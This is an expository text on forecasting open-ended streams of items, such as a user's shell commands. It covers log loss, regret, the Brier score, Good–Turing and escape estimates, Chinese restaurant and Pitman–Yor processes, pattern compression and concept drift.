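Log loss in bits is also the length of a compressed file. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a matching code that gives an item of probability q a codeword of −log₂ q bits, rounded up. With probabilities of 0.5 for ls, 0.25 for cd and 0.125 each for vi and make, the codewords could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a program can decode the file without separators. If the probabilities are right, the average length is 1.75 bits per command, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords had the same length.

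A compressor that rounded up for every item would waste many bits. Ten items in a row, each with probability 0.8, have a total loss of 3.22 bits, but ten separate codewords would take at least 10 bits. A code for whole sequences rounds up only once, so it wastes less than one bit however long the sequence is.

One can use a code without believing that its probabilities are true, or that true probabilities exist. Someone who, like Dawid, doubts that any process generates the data can't interpret log loss as entropy plus KL divergence, but a smaller total loss still means a shorter file.

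The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses file length to choose between models. A model here is a family of distributions, such as coins of every possible bias. Scoring each model by its best-fitting member would favour complicated models too much. For instance, a model in which each item depends on enough of the preceding ones has a member that gives the observed sequence probability 1. In the prequential form of the principle, each model forecasts every item with parameters estimated only from earlier items, so memorising noise doesn't help, and the model with the smallest total log loss is chosen.

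### Regret

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus that of a reference predictor chosen with hindsight. Jia and colleagues use the member of a given class with the lowest loss as the reference. Under log loss, the regret is then the log of the ratio of the best member's probability for the sequence to the predictor's.

The coin predictor with the forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) gave heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/12, a loss of 2.48 nats. The best fixed forecast in hindsight, which gives heads a probability of 2/3 on every toss, assigns the sequence a probability of 4/27, a loss of 1.91 nats, so the regret is 0.58 nats. For three heads in a row, the coin predictor's probability is 1/4 and the best fixed forecast's is 1, so the regret rises to 1.39 nats.

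A formula that Jia and colleagues attribute to Shtarkov shows how far a better predictor could reduce this worst case. It adds up the highest probability that any member of the class gives to each possible sequence, then takes the log of the sum. For three tosses, the two sequences with identical outcomes contribute 1 each and the other six contribute 4/27 each, so the sum is 2.89 and its log is 1.06. No predictor can guarantee a regret below 1.06 nats. The predictor that guarantees exactly 1.06 gives each sequence a probability proportional to its contribution, but this requires the number of tosses in advance, which is impossible in an endless stream.

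For longer sequences, Grünwald gives a result that Rissanen and Dawid discovered independently in 1984. If the data come from a distribution in a model with k parameters, then under certain conditions the regret of forecasting with successive estimates is about (k/2) ln n after n observations, plus a term that stays bounded. With 1,000 observations, each parameter adds about 3.5 nats of regret. A ten-parameter model would therefore have to fit the data about 31 nats better than a one-parameter model to have the lower total loss. The formula assumes a fixed number of parameters, but in an open-ended stream each previously unseen item adds another frequency to estimate.

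The reference can also be a predictor that knows the true probability law. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) uses this reference and allows the law to change over time, as long as the forecasts don't influence it.

Low regret indicates good forecasts only if the reference itself forecasts well. When frequencies change, even the best fixed forecast may be poor, so some researchers use references that can switch between forecasts.

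### Log loss against the Brier score

The main alternative is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. It sums, over all items, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the item that occurred and 0 for the others. Its expected value splits in the same way as expected log loss. An item with true probability p and forecast q contributes p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecast affects only the last term, so the expected excess over the best possible score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper too.

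The two rules can still disagree about which of two errors is worse. Madani compares mistaking a one-in-twenty event for a one-in-a-hundred event with forecasting 0.5 for an event whose true probability is 0.55. If the only outcomes are that the event happens or doesn't, the expected excess losses are:

| Rule | Forecast 0.01, truth 0.05 | Forecast 0.5, truth 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.041 | 0.005 |
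| Brier score | 0.0032 | 0.0050 |

Log loss penalizes the error on the rare event about eight times as heavily, while the Brier score penalizes it only about two thirds as heavily. MacKay attributes the difference to each rule's sensitivity to a small error at different true probabilities p. The Brier score is equally sensitive at every p, while the sensitivity of log loss is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 21 at 0.05 and about 101 at 0.01.

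Which ranking is better depends on how people use the forecasts. Suppose a system preloads a file whenever the probability that the user will need it, times the benefit of having it ready, exceeds the value of the resources used to load it. A forecast of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 leads to a wrong decision if the benefit is between 20 and 100 times that value. A forecast of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.55 does so only if the benefit is between 1.8 and 2 times that value. Madani prefers log loss for this kind of reason, since items in his application carry different rewards and their probabilities range from above 0.1 down to about 0.01. He found the Brier score adequate for earlier work on professional sports games, where probabilities were close to 0.5.

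Even log loss doesn't treat equal ratios equally, because it weights each one by how often the item occurs. In another of Madani's examples, the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. Halving the forecast for the most common item adds as much to the expected log loss as dividing the forecast for the rarest by about a thousand. A predictor can therefore have a good average log loss and still be badly wrong about rare items.

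Another argument for log loss is that it is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the item that occurred. MacKay imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second gave 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher because the second put all the remaining probability on a draw. Log loss ranks the second higher because they gave the win more probability. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* likewise concludes that the quadratic rule ranks forecasters poorly compared with the logarithmic rule.

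With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only local proper rule, apart from rescaling or adding a constant. To see why, suppose the loss is a smooth function s(q) of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, then shifting a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. This requires p × s′(p) to be the same for every outcome, where s′ is the slope of s, and only a logarithm has this property for all distributions. With two outcomes, the condition links only p and 1 − p, so many other rules satisfy it. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves the same result without assuming that s is smooth.

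Locality isn't obviously a virtue, though. If Brazil wins, the risk a forecaster took by ruling out a Brazilian defeat doesn't affect the log loss. Over many matches, log loss does penalize such forecasts, but only when the neglected outcome occurs.

The Brier score has the advantage that it never exceeds 2 for one forecast, so a single surprise can't decide a long comparison. Under log loss, one item with a forecast of 0.0001 adds 9.2 nats, about as much as 13 fair coin tosses. The Brier score is also symmetric. Forecasting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 raises the expected score by the same amount as forecasting 0.05 when the true probability is 0.01. Under log loss, the underestimate raises the expected loss by 0.041 nats and the overestimate by 0.025. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, shows that four desirable properties single out the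 quadratic rule, up to a change of scale and starting point. Symmetry is attractive when comparing two theories without knowing which is true, but less so for a stream, where an underestimate and an overestimate can have very different consequences.

Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited observations, so an assessor has to choose the rule to suit the application.

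### The infinite penalty for a forecast of zero

If an item occurs after a predictor gave it probability 0, as `make` does in the ten-command example, the total log loss is infinite whatever happens later. Two predictors that each make this mistake once get the same total, even if one is far better on every other step. The regret of one against the other is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

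Betting and coding both explain why the loss is infinite when an item given probability 0 occurs. MacKay compares the penalty to that of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. In coding, an item with probability 0 has no codeword, so no file of any length can record that it occurred. Capping the loss avoids infinite totals, but the capped rule may no longer be strictly proper.

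With only two outcomes, the coin predictor's rule avoids the problem because it in effect adds one imaginary observation of each to the counts. In Grünwald's example, the sequence begins 0, 0, 1, and the rule gives the 1 a probability of 1/4, so the loss is 1.39 nats instead of infinity. This remedy needs a finite list of outcomes, which an open-ended stream doesn't have.

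## Giving probability to items never seen before

When the list of items is open-ended, the coin predictor's imaginary observations need a replacement. To find one, we assume for now that every item is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Only the counts of past items then matter, not their order. After the ten commands, the counts are ls 4, cd 2, vi 2, make 1 and git 1.

In the formulas below, n is the number of items so far (10), k is the number of distinct items (5), n_j is the count of item j, and f_r is the number of distinct items that have occurred exactly r times. Here f₁ = 2, f₂ = 2, f₃ = 0 and f₄ = 1.

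### Laplace's rule and the length of the list

If there are t possible items, Laplace's rule gives item j a probability of (n_j + 1)/(n + t). *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) explains that the rule follows from treating all possible sets of t probabilities as equally likely at the start.

The rule's probabilities depend heavily on t, the number of possible commands. If the user could type only the five commands seen so far, ls would get 5/15 and a new command would get zero. With 100 possible commands, the 95 unseen ones would share 95/110, or 0.86, and ls would get less than 0.05. With a million, the unseen commands would share more than 0.9999. The rule can therefore give almost any new-item probability from the same ten observations, and it gives no forecast if the list of possible commands is infinite.

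A smaller imaginary count doesn't solve this by itself. With an imaginary count of β for each item, the general form is (n_j + β)/(n + tβ). *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) studies this form for sources with two outcomes. A common choice is β = 1/2, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. With a million possible commands, that rule still gives the unseen ones a total probability of more than 0.9999. But if β shrinks as the list grows, with β = θ/t for a fixed θ, the total probability of the unseen items approaches θ/(n + θ) as t goes to infinity. This is the new-item probability in the Chinese restaurant process, described below.

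The mathematician Augustus De Morgan found a simpler remedy in 1838. He added one extra category for everything not yet seen and gave it a probability of 1/(n + t + 1). De Morgan raised t whenever a new type appeared, so the probability of a new item after the ten commands is 1/16. Zabell prefers to fix t at the number of types known beforehand. If that number is zero, the probability is 1/11.

### The Good–Turing estimate

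Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced this problem while working on the German Enigma cipher. British intelligence had the book from which U-boat commanders chose their secret keys, and recorded which pages they had used in messages already decrypted. Turing and Good wanted to estimate how likely each page was, including pages nobody had used yet (Santhanam, 2006, *Probability estimation and compression involving large alphabets*). Good published the method in 1953 and gave Turing most of the credit. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

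The Good–Turing new-item probability is f₁/n, the share of observations that belong to items seen exactly once. For the ten commands it is 2/10.

One way to justify this is to leave out each observation in turn and check whether the same item appears among the others. Only make and git do not reappear, so two of the ten observations would have been new to someone who had seen the other nine. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) uses this leave-one-out argument to show that the estimate's average squared error is at most of order 1/n.

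An item with probability p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, summed over all items. This is also the probability that draw n differs from all n − 1 draws before it. The estimate f₁/n is therefore correct on average for a predictor that has seen n − 1 items. For draw n + 1, it is slightly too high on average, by at most 0.04 when n is 10. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) traces this overlooked bias to the Poisson model behind the original derivation, in which the sample size is random.

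The argument assumes only independent draws from a fixed distribution. Good describes the methods as "assuming virtually nothing about the underlying population" in the abstract reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*. In simulations with a uniform and a geometric distribution, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true probability of a new item and became steadier with more observations.

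The estimate can be erratic when there are few observations. If the tenth command had been another new one instead of a second vi, f₁ would be 4 and the estimate would double to 0.4. After the first two commands, ls and cd, both items have occurred once, so the estimate is 1. The third command is ls again, and a predictor that used the formula unmodified would incur an infinite loss because it would have given ls a probability of 0.

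Good and Turing also gave a formula for items already seen, which assigns an item seen r times a probability of (r + 1)/n × f_{r+1}/f_r. This gives make and git 0.2 each, but it gives cd, vi and ls 0, because no command has occurred three or five times. Good therefore recommended smoothing the values of f_r first. One of the simplest repairs Santhanam analyses replaces each f_r that is 0 by 1 and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The forecast is then 0.36 for ls, 0.11 each for cd and vi, 0.14 each for make and git, and 0.14 for a new command. Commands typed once still get a higher probability than commands typed twice. A common compromise is to apply Good–Turing only to low counts and use relative frequencies for high ones, but Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Besting Good–Turing* that this requires choosing a threshold.

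### Escape rules in text compression

Witten and Bell called estimating a new item's probability the zero-frequency problem. *The Zero Frequency Problem* (1989) explains that reserving a code for every possible item is wasteful because many of them never occur. Compressors usually reserve one codeword, the escape, to signal a new item and then spell the item out, so the escape probability is the probability that the next item is new.

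The rules for setting the escape probability are named by letter. Method A uses 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 after the ten commands. Method C uses k/(n + k), which is 5/15. In the lecture slides *Statistics III*, Rosner explains method C by noting that an unseen item, when it appears, is a first occurrence, so the rate of first occurrences so far is a guide to the chance of another. Five of the ten commands were first occurrences. Method C also counts each escape as a separate event, so there are 15 events, of which five are escapes. A familiar item gets n_j/(n + k), which is 4/15 for ls.

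Before step 7, the predictor has seen six commands, three of them distinct, so the escape probability is 3/9. When make then arrives, the escape adds 1.10 nats to the loss, whereas relative frequencies gave an infinite loss.

Method C has no probability model behind it, and one consequence is that it isn't exchangeable: the probability of a sequence can depend on the order of its items. Treating "new" as a single event, the method gives ls, ls, cd a probability of 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but gives ls, cd, ls a probability of 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Nothing justifies this difference if the draws are independent.

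### The Chinese restaurant process and its extension

The Chinese restaurant process takes its name from a story about seating. Each customer who enters a restaurant joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant θ, the concentration. Customers stand for observations and tables for items, so

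- the new-item probability is θ/(n + θ),
- item j has probability n_j/(n + θ).

With θ = 1, the new-item probability after the ten commands is 1/11 and ls gets 4/11. Zabell describes an equivalent urn containing a black ball of weight θ, the "mutator". Drawing the mutator adds a ball of a new colour, while drawing a coloured ball adds another of the same colour. The process is exchangeable if "new" counts as a single event. For example, with θ = 1, the sequences (ls, ls, cd) and (ls, cd, ls) both have probability 1/6.

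With θ = 1, the expected number of different items after ten draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9, but the user typed five. Raising θ to about 3.3 would make the expected number five and increase the probability of a new item to 0.25.

The number of different items grows only as the logarithm of n in this process, which is too slow for many vocabularies. The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount d between 0 and 1:

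- the new-item probability is (θ + dk)/(n + θ),
- item j has probability (n_j − d)/(n + θ).

Each familiar item loses d from its count, and the total goes to new items. With d = 0.5 and θ = 1, the new-item probability is 3.5/11, the same as the probability of ls. The probability of make, which has occurred once, falls to 0.5/11. In *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*, Pitman (1995) studied the wider family to which both processes belong. Language modellers had also been subtracting a constant from counts, which they call absolute discounting. In *The power of absolute discounting*, Falahatgar, Ohannessian and colleagues show that this technique is closely related to Good–Turing and analyse it using power-law distributions, in which a few items are common and a great many are rare.

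In a Pitman–Yor process with a positive discount d, the number of different items in n draws grows roughly as nᵈ. With d = 0.5 and concentration θ = 1, the expected number after 2,000 draws is about 99, compared with about 8 for the Chinese restaurant process with θ = 1. Davison and Hirsh's average user typed 77 different commands in a little over 2,000. The Chinese restaurant process could match that figure too with θ of about 16, so one total isn't enough to choose between the two processes. The next 2,000 commands would distinguish them, because the expected number of further different commands is about 11 under the Chinese restaurant process with θ = 16 and about 42 under this Pitman–Yor process.

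### Why the four answers differ

The four rules give different probabilities mainly because they use different features of the record. The table shows their results for the ten commands and for two invented records that also have ten observations and five different items.

| Rule | Counts 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Counts 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Counts 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing, f₁/n | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
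| Method C, k/(n + k) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chinese restaurant, θ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5, θ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Good–Turing bases the probability of a new item on the number of items seen exactly once, so the probability is zero if every item has recurred. In Method C and Pitman–Yor, it depends on the number of different items, regardless of how often each has occurred. In the Chinese restaurant process, it depends only on the length of the record and θ, so any information about how varied the stream is must come through θ.

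Santhanam discusses a long sequence of n observations of the form aabbcc..., in which every item occurs exactly twice. Half of the observations were new when they arrived, which suggests a new-item probability of 1/2. Good–Turing gives 0, method C gives 1/3, and Pitman–Yor with d = 0.5 approaches 1/4. The fixed distribution that makes the sequence most likely has about 0.62n equally common items. Of these, 0.5n have appeared, so the chance of drawing one of the remaining 0.12n is about 0.2. For this sequence, at least, both 1/2 and the Good–Turing estimate are far from that value.

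### That something new will come, and which new thing

All of these rules forecast only whether the next item will be new. To forecast which new item it will be, a predictor needs a second distribution. Hansen and Pitman (2000), in *Prediction rules for exchangeable sequences related to species sampling*, study schemes in which the next item is one of the familiar ones with certain probabilities and is otherwise a fresh draw from a separate distribution ν. In their setting, the probabilities of the familiar items depend only on which past observations were the same as each other, not on the items' names.

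For commands, ν could be a simple spelling model that treats the 26 letters and an end marker as equally likely at each position. The word `make` then has a probability of 27⁻⁵, about one in 14 million, so spelling it adds a loss of 16.5 nats. Signalling a new item with method C's escape added only 1.10 nats. Reducing the larger loss would require a better spelling model, not a better new-item probability.

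Counts can help somewhat with the second question. *A Unified Framework* extends the leave-one-out estimate to unseen items that have a given property, as long as the property is chosen beforehand. Among the ten commands, git is the only three-letter command that occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next command is both new and three letters long is 1/10.

### Kieffer's limit

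The second question has no fully general answer. In 1978 John Kieffer proved that no single coding method can approach the best possible performance for every distribution over an infinite list of items, even if the draws are independent and the distribution never changes.

For any predictor that gives probabilities to named items, some true distribution makes its expected log loss infinite at every step and after any history. The possible histories are countable, so we can average the predictor's forecasts after all of them into one distribution Q, with a positive weight on each history. The probabilities in Q sum to at most 1, so there are items with probabilities as small as we like. We can choose one item whose probability under Q is below e⁻², another below e⁻⁴, another below e⁻⁸, and so on, doubling the exponent each time. Suppose the true probabilities of these items are 1/2, 1/4,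 1/8 and so on. Each item then adds at least 1 nat to the expected loss of Q (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, ...), so the total is infinite. Each of the predictor's forecasts is at most a fixed multiple of Q, so its expected loss is infinite too. Someone who knew the true distribution would lose only 1.39 nats per item on average.

This distribution is contrived, and Kieffer also identified when the difficulty disappears. Universal coding is possible for a collection of sources if some single distribution has a finite KL divergence from each of them. The spelling model uses 3.3 nats per character, so it meets this condition for independent draws whenever the average command length is finite, as it surely is for real commands. But the condition guarantees only that the coding eventually succeeds, with no single bound for all the sources on how long that takes.

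Long finite lists cause a milder version of the problem. Santhanam shows that when the list is much longer than the record, the worst-case excess loss per item grows roughly as the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. For 2,000 observations and a million possible items, the excess is about 6 nats per item, which is large enough to make the guarantee useless.

### Predicting the pattern of repetitions

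Orlitsky, Santhanam and Zhang (2004), in *Universal compression of memoryless sources over unknown alphabets*, avoid the limit by separating the items' names from the order in which they recur. They number the distinct items in order of first appearance, replace each item with its number, and call the resulting sequence the pattern. The pattern of the word abracadabra is 1 2 3 1 4 1 5 1 2 3 1, and the pattern of the ten commands is 1 2 1 3 1 2 4 1 5 3. At each step, the predictor gives a probability to each number used so far and to the next unused number, which stands for any new item.

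Patterns are much easier to predict than names because many of them must have the same probability. If the draws are independent, the probability of a pattern depends only on its profile, which records how many items occur once, how many twice, and so on. Sequences of length 10 have 115,975 patterns but only 42 profiles, one for each way of writing 10 as a sum of positive whole numbers. The pattern of the ten commands shares the profile 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 with 9,449 others, so no fixed distribution can give it a probability above 1/9,450.

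A predictor that gives each profile a probability of 1/42 and divides it equally among that profile's patterns loses at most ln 42, or 3.74 nats, more than the best fixed distribution over the ten steps, however many items that distribution has. G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan's result on sums of whole numbers implies that there are at most e^(2.57√n) profiles for n items. The excess loss is therefore at most 2.57/√n nats per item, which is 0.026 for 10,000 items and goes to 0 as n grows.

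That predictor requires the sequence length in advance, but Santhanam also gives two that don't. One has a total excess of order √n, but with a larger constant, and it takes an impractical amount of computation. The other needs only a fixed number of operations per item, and its total excess is of order n^(2/3) bits, with a constant below 10. These guarantees are informative only for long streams, since for 1,000 items the faster method's bound can be as high as one bit per item. Acharya, Das and colleagues, in *Tight Bounds for Universal Compression of Large Alphabets*, later showed that the best achievable worst-case excess grows as n^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

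The predictor must still assign probability to the items' names. If the distribution is unknown, practically all the excess loss comes from the dictionary that links numbers to items, and Kieffer's limit still applies to that part of the loss.

### Laplace and Good–Turing compared

"Always Good Turing" (Orlitsky, Santhanam and Zhang, *Science*, 2003) uses patterns to compare the classical rules. Santhanam adapts the paper in his dissertation. The paper measures each rule's attenuation. For each pattern, it divides the highest probability that any fixed distribution gives the pattern by the probability the rule gives it, then converts this ratio to an average factor per item. The attenuation is the worst case of this factor over long patterns, and its logarithm is a worst-case regret per item.

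For Laplace's rule with one extra category for new items, the attenuation has no upper limit. This is because of sequences in which every item is different, such as DNA samples from many animals. A distribution spread over enough items gives such a pattern a probability close to 1. But after n different items, Laplace's rule gives a new item a probability of only 1/(2n + 1), which is 1/21 after ten items, so the probability it gives a new item falls even as evidence grows that every item will be new.

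When each f_r of 0 is replaced by 1, Good–Turing has an attenuation between 1.39 and 2, which is a regret of 0.33 to 0.69 nats per item. The lower bound comes from a sequence that starts with items 1 and 2 and then repeats 1, 3, 2 indefinitely. A uniform forecast over the three items would give each arrival a probability of 1/3. The Good–Turing forecasts depend on whether two items have the same count at that moment, and successive arrivals get probabilities of about 1/6, 1/3 and 1/4. The new predictors' attenuation approaches 1, so their worst-case regret per item approaches 0.

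A variant of Laplace's rule does much better than the original. It first estimates the chance of a new item as (k + 1)/(n + 2), then divides the remaining probability among the familiar items in proportion to their counts. Its attenuation is between 2.65 and 2.85, so most of the original rule's failure comes from treating "new" as one more category alongside the familiar items.

Worst-case loss is a poor predictor of loss on ordinary streams, and the rules rank differently on the ten commands. The table gives each rule's total log loss on the pattern. No fixed distribution could have had a total loss below 9.15 nats.

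| Rule | Total loss on the pattern (nats) |
|---|---|
| Method C | 12.46 |
| Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5, θ = 1 | 12.75 |
| Chinese restaurant, θ = 1 | 13.31 |
| Laplace with one category for new items | 14.27 |
| Good–Turing, smoothed | 15.28 |

Half of these commands were new when they arrived, which favours the two rules with the highest new-item probabilities. Good–Turing comes last because its estimates for individual items are poor when so few items share a count. A longer stream with fewer new items could easily reverse the order.

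### Estimating the spread of probabilities

Work on large alphabets now tends to compare a method with an estimator that has extra information about the true distribution. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, Orlitsky and Suresh used an estimator that is given the true probabilities but not which item has which. A version of Good–Turing comes close to this estimator's accuracy as the sample grows, but Han and colleagues proved in 2025 that Good–Turing approaches it more slowly than the best possible method.

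Their replacement treats each item's expected count as a draw from an unknown distribution G, and finds the G that makes the observed counts most probable. An item seen r times then has an estimated count of (r + 1)g(r + 1)/g(r), where g(r) is the probability that an item occurs r times under the fitted G. This is the Good–Turing formula with fitted values in place of the jagged f_r. This method never gives an item a lower probability than one seen less often.

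Han and colleagues tested the method on *Hamlet* (28,799 words, 4,804 of them distinct), *The Fellowship of the Ring* and US census data. The method had a lower KL divergence than Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes, whether they drew words at random or read from the beginning. They also fitted G to all of *Hamlet* and used it on a fifth of each of 38 other Shakespeare plays. The fitted G beat Good–Turing on 32 of them but did not transfer to Tolkien. The spread of word frequencies is apparently a property of an author or genre that a predictor can learn once and reuse.

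However, the method does not solve the open-ended problem, because it assumes a list of known length and its error bound grows slowly with that length. No one yet knows whether any method can achieve the same rate with no dependence on the list.

### Possibilities nobody has conceived

One philosophical objection to giving probability to unseen items is that a Bayesian agent can't assign probability to something it has never thought of. Zabell distinguishes this from observing an event that the agent had considered and judged impossible. If the event is wholly unanticipated, "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with", and the agent seems to have to start again. Richard Price encountered this problem in the 1760s, when he imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of sides. He argued that the first throw shows only that the solid has the side that came up, and that reasoning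 about chances can start only after that throw.

Zabell's reply depends on what the agent regards as symmetrical. Ordinary exchangeability requires a list of the possible items. But an agent can judge all patterns with the same profile equally likely without naming any item, because a pattern records only which observations were alike. J. F. C. Kingman developed the mathematics of such judgements in the 1970s for population genetics, and De Morgan's rule belongs to an especially simple class of them. A naturalist in an unexplored forest can therefore assign a reasonable probability to seeing a new species without being able to imagine any particular one, such as the giant panda.

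This answers the objection only for surprises that fit a classification chosen in advance. The naturalist has already decided that observations are animals and that animals come in species, and the urn has no ball for an outcome that doesn't fit this scheme. The stream of commands is an easier case still, because every new command is a string of characters, and anyone can describe the set of all strings in advance.

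Philosophers of science face a harder version of this problem with the catch-all hypothesis, the claim that no theory proposed so far is true. An agent can reserve some probability for the catch-all, but to update on evidence the agent also needs the probability of that evidence if the catch-all is true. That probability has no obvious value, because the catch-all implies no definite prediction. New items, by contrast, have arrived many times before, so an assessor can check whether they arrive about as often as the predictor forecast.

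The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between old probabilities stay the same when a new possibility comes to light. If ls was twice as probable as cd before anyone had heard of git, it should still be twice as probable afterwards, although both probabilities may shrink. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that De Morgan's model, the Chinese restaurant process and the Pitman–Yor process satisfy the principle, but that judging patterns with the same profile equally likely does not guarantee it.

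Smoothed Good–Turing violates this principle. Before git arrives at step 9, ls is five times as probable as vi. Afterwards it is seven and a half times as probable, because a third command with a single occurrence lowers the estimated chance that a command seen once will recur. That inference seems sensible, though a defender of the principle could attribute the change to the evidence from git's occurrence rather than to the mere discovery that git exists.

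Critics, including the philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argue that discovering a possibility can itself be a good reason to change the old ratios. Someone who learns of a command z that changes directories faster than cd should probably lower the probability of cd and leave that of ls almost unchanged, since z competes only with cd. The defender can again separate becoming aware of z from learning what it does, but in practice people rarely learn of a possibility without learning something about it.

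The Chinese restaurant process can't make this adjustment, because it doesn't use any information about what the items are. After the ten commands, cd would stay half as probable as ls until one of the two occurred again, even after a thousand other commands.

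## Why averaging over the whole past fails when the stream changes

The Good–Turing estimate, the Chinese restaurant process and the other rules for new items use counts over the whole record and assume that every item is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the probabilities change, the counts mix observations from before and after the change, which can make predictions inaccurate for a very long time.

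### Kinds of change

Machine learning researchers call a change in the distribution "concept drift." *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by the points where it starts and ends. In an abrupt drift, the two points coincide. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist, and a growing share of observations comes from the new one. In an incremental drift, a single distribution moves through intermediate stages.

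If the items are independent, the last two can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose vi has probability 0.2 under the old distribution and 0 under the new one, and the old distribution applies at a given step with probability 0.7. The probability of vi is then 0.14, the same as if a single distribution had moved 30% of the way from old to new. The distinction matters only if neighbouring steps tend to share a distribution, as when a user works in sessions.

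An old distribution can also come back. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls this recurrent drift and distinguishes it from gradual drift by the interval that passes before the return. Someone who programs on weekdays and writes a thesis at weekends produces such a stream. When a distribution returns, the old observations from it become useful again, and a predictor that has discarded them must relearn it.

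In an open-ended stream, items also appear and disappear. Madani treats both as extreme changes in the probability of one item. An item may keep a probability of 0.03 for a long time while more common items appear and disappear. The share of one-off items can change too, for example from 1% of the stream to 10% and back.

A stream can change because of something outside the predictor or because of the predictor's own forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates both with hospital data. An ageing population changes the data whatever model the hospital uses, so the change is exogenous. A model that forecasts readmissions causes an endogenous change if staff give preventive care to the patients it rates as high-risk. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) defines endogenous drift differently, as any change in how one variable in the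 data source affects another, such as a patient's growing resistance to a drug. Madani's Prediction Games program changes its own stream by creating new concepts. Its designers can limit how fast it does so, but they can't limit how fast the outside world changes.

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model streams in which a fraction α of the data comes from an outside distribution that changes by itself, and the rest responds to the current forecast. Suppose all the data responds to the forecast, and an item's share of users' choices is 0.1 plus half of its forecast, because the system recommends likely items more often. If the system keeps resetting its forecast to the latest share, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, and approaches 0.2, where forecast and outcome agree. The distance to 0.2 halves each time. If outside events determined half of the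 stream, the distance to the point of agreement would shrink by three quarters each time, but that point could itself move. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total excess loss grows with how far it moves.

Feedback also makes predictors harder to compare. The entropy cancels from the difference between two log losses only if both predictors forecast the same stream. If forecasts influence the items, each predictor would have produced a different stream, and the entropies of those streams may differ.

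### Exchangeable predictors and the order of the stream

An exchangeable predictor has the same total log loss on every reordering of a sequence, so it can't benefit from any information in the order, including which items are recent.

Suppose a user types ls 500 times and then cd 500 times. The coin predictor with the forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) loses 6 nats on the first half and 690 on the second. It loses the same total, 696 nats, if we shuffle the thousand commands. Forecasting 0.5 at every step would lose 693. A rule that gives the previous command a probability of 0.99 loses about 15 nats on the original stream and about 2,300 on a typical shuffled one.

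Another exchangeable predictor couldn't do much better, because it has to give the same probability to each of the about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ orderings of 500 ls and 500 cd. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so its loss on each ordering is at least 689 nats.

By de Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Local Exchangeability* (Campbell, Syed and colleagues, 2019), an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sequences of independent draws, each from one fixed distribution. An exchangeable predictor therefore forecasts as if a single unknown distribution generated the entire stream, and no observation can change that assumption. Even after 500 `ls` commands followed by 500 `cd` commands, it treats the clean break as a coincidence.

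*A survey of non-exchangeable priors for Bayesian nonparametric models* (2012) lists the Chinese restaurant and Pitman–Yor processes among the standard models that assume exchangeability. *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (2009) gives dated news articles as an example of data that this assumption doesn't suit. *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering* (2022) criticizes the Chinese restaurant process for a second property, consistency. When some observations go unrecorded, the process treats the rest as if the missing ones had never existed. In a changing stream, though, a gap of a thousand unrecorded steps should make the older counts less trustworthy.

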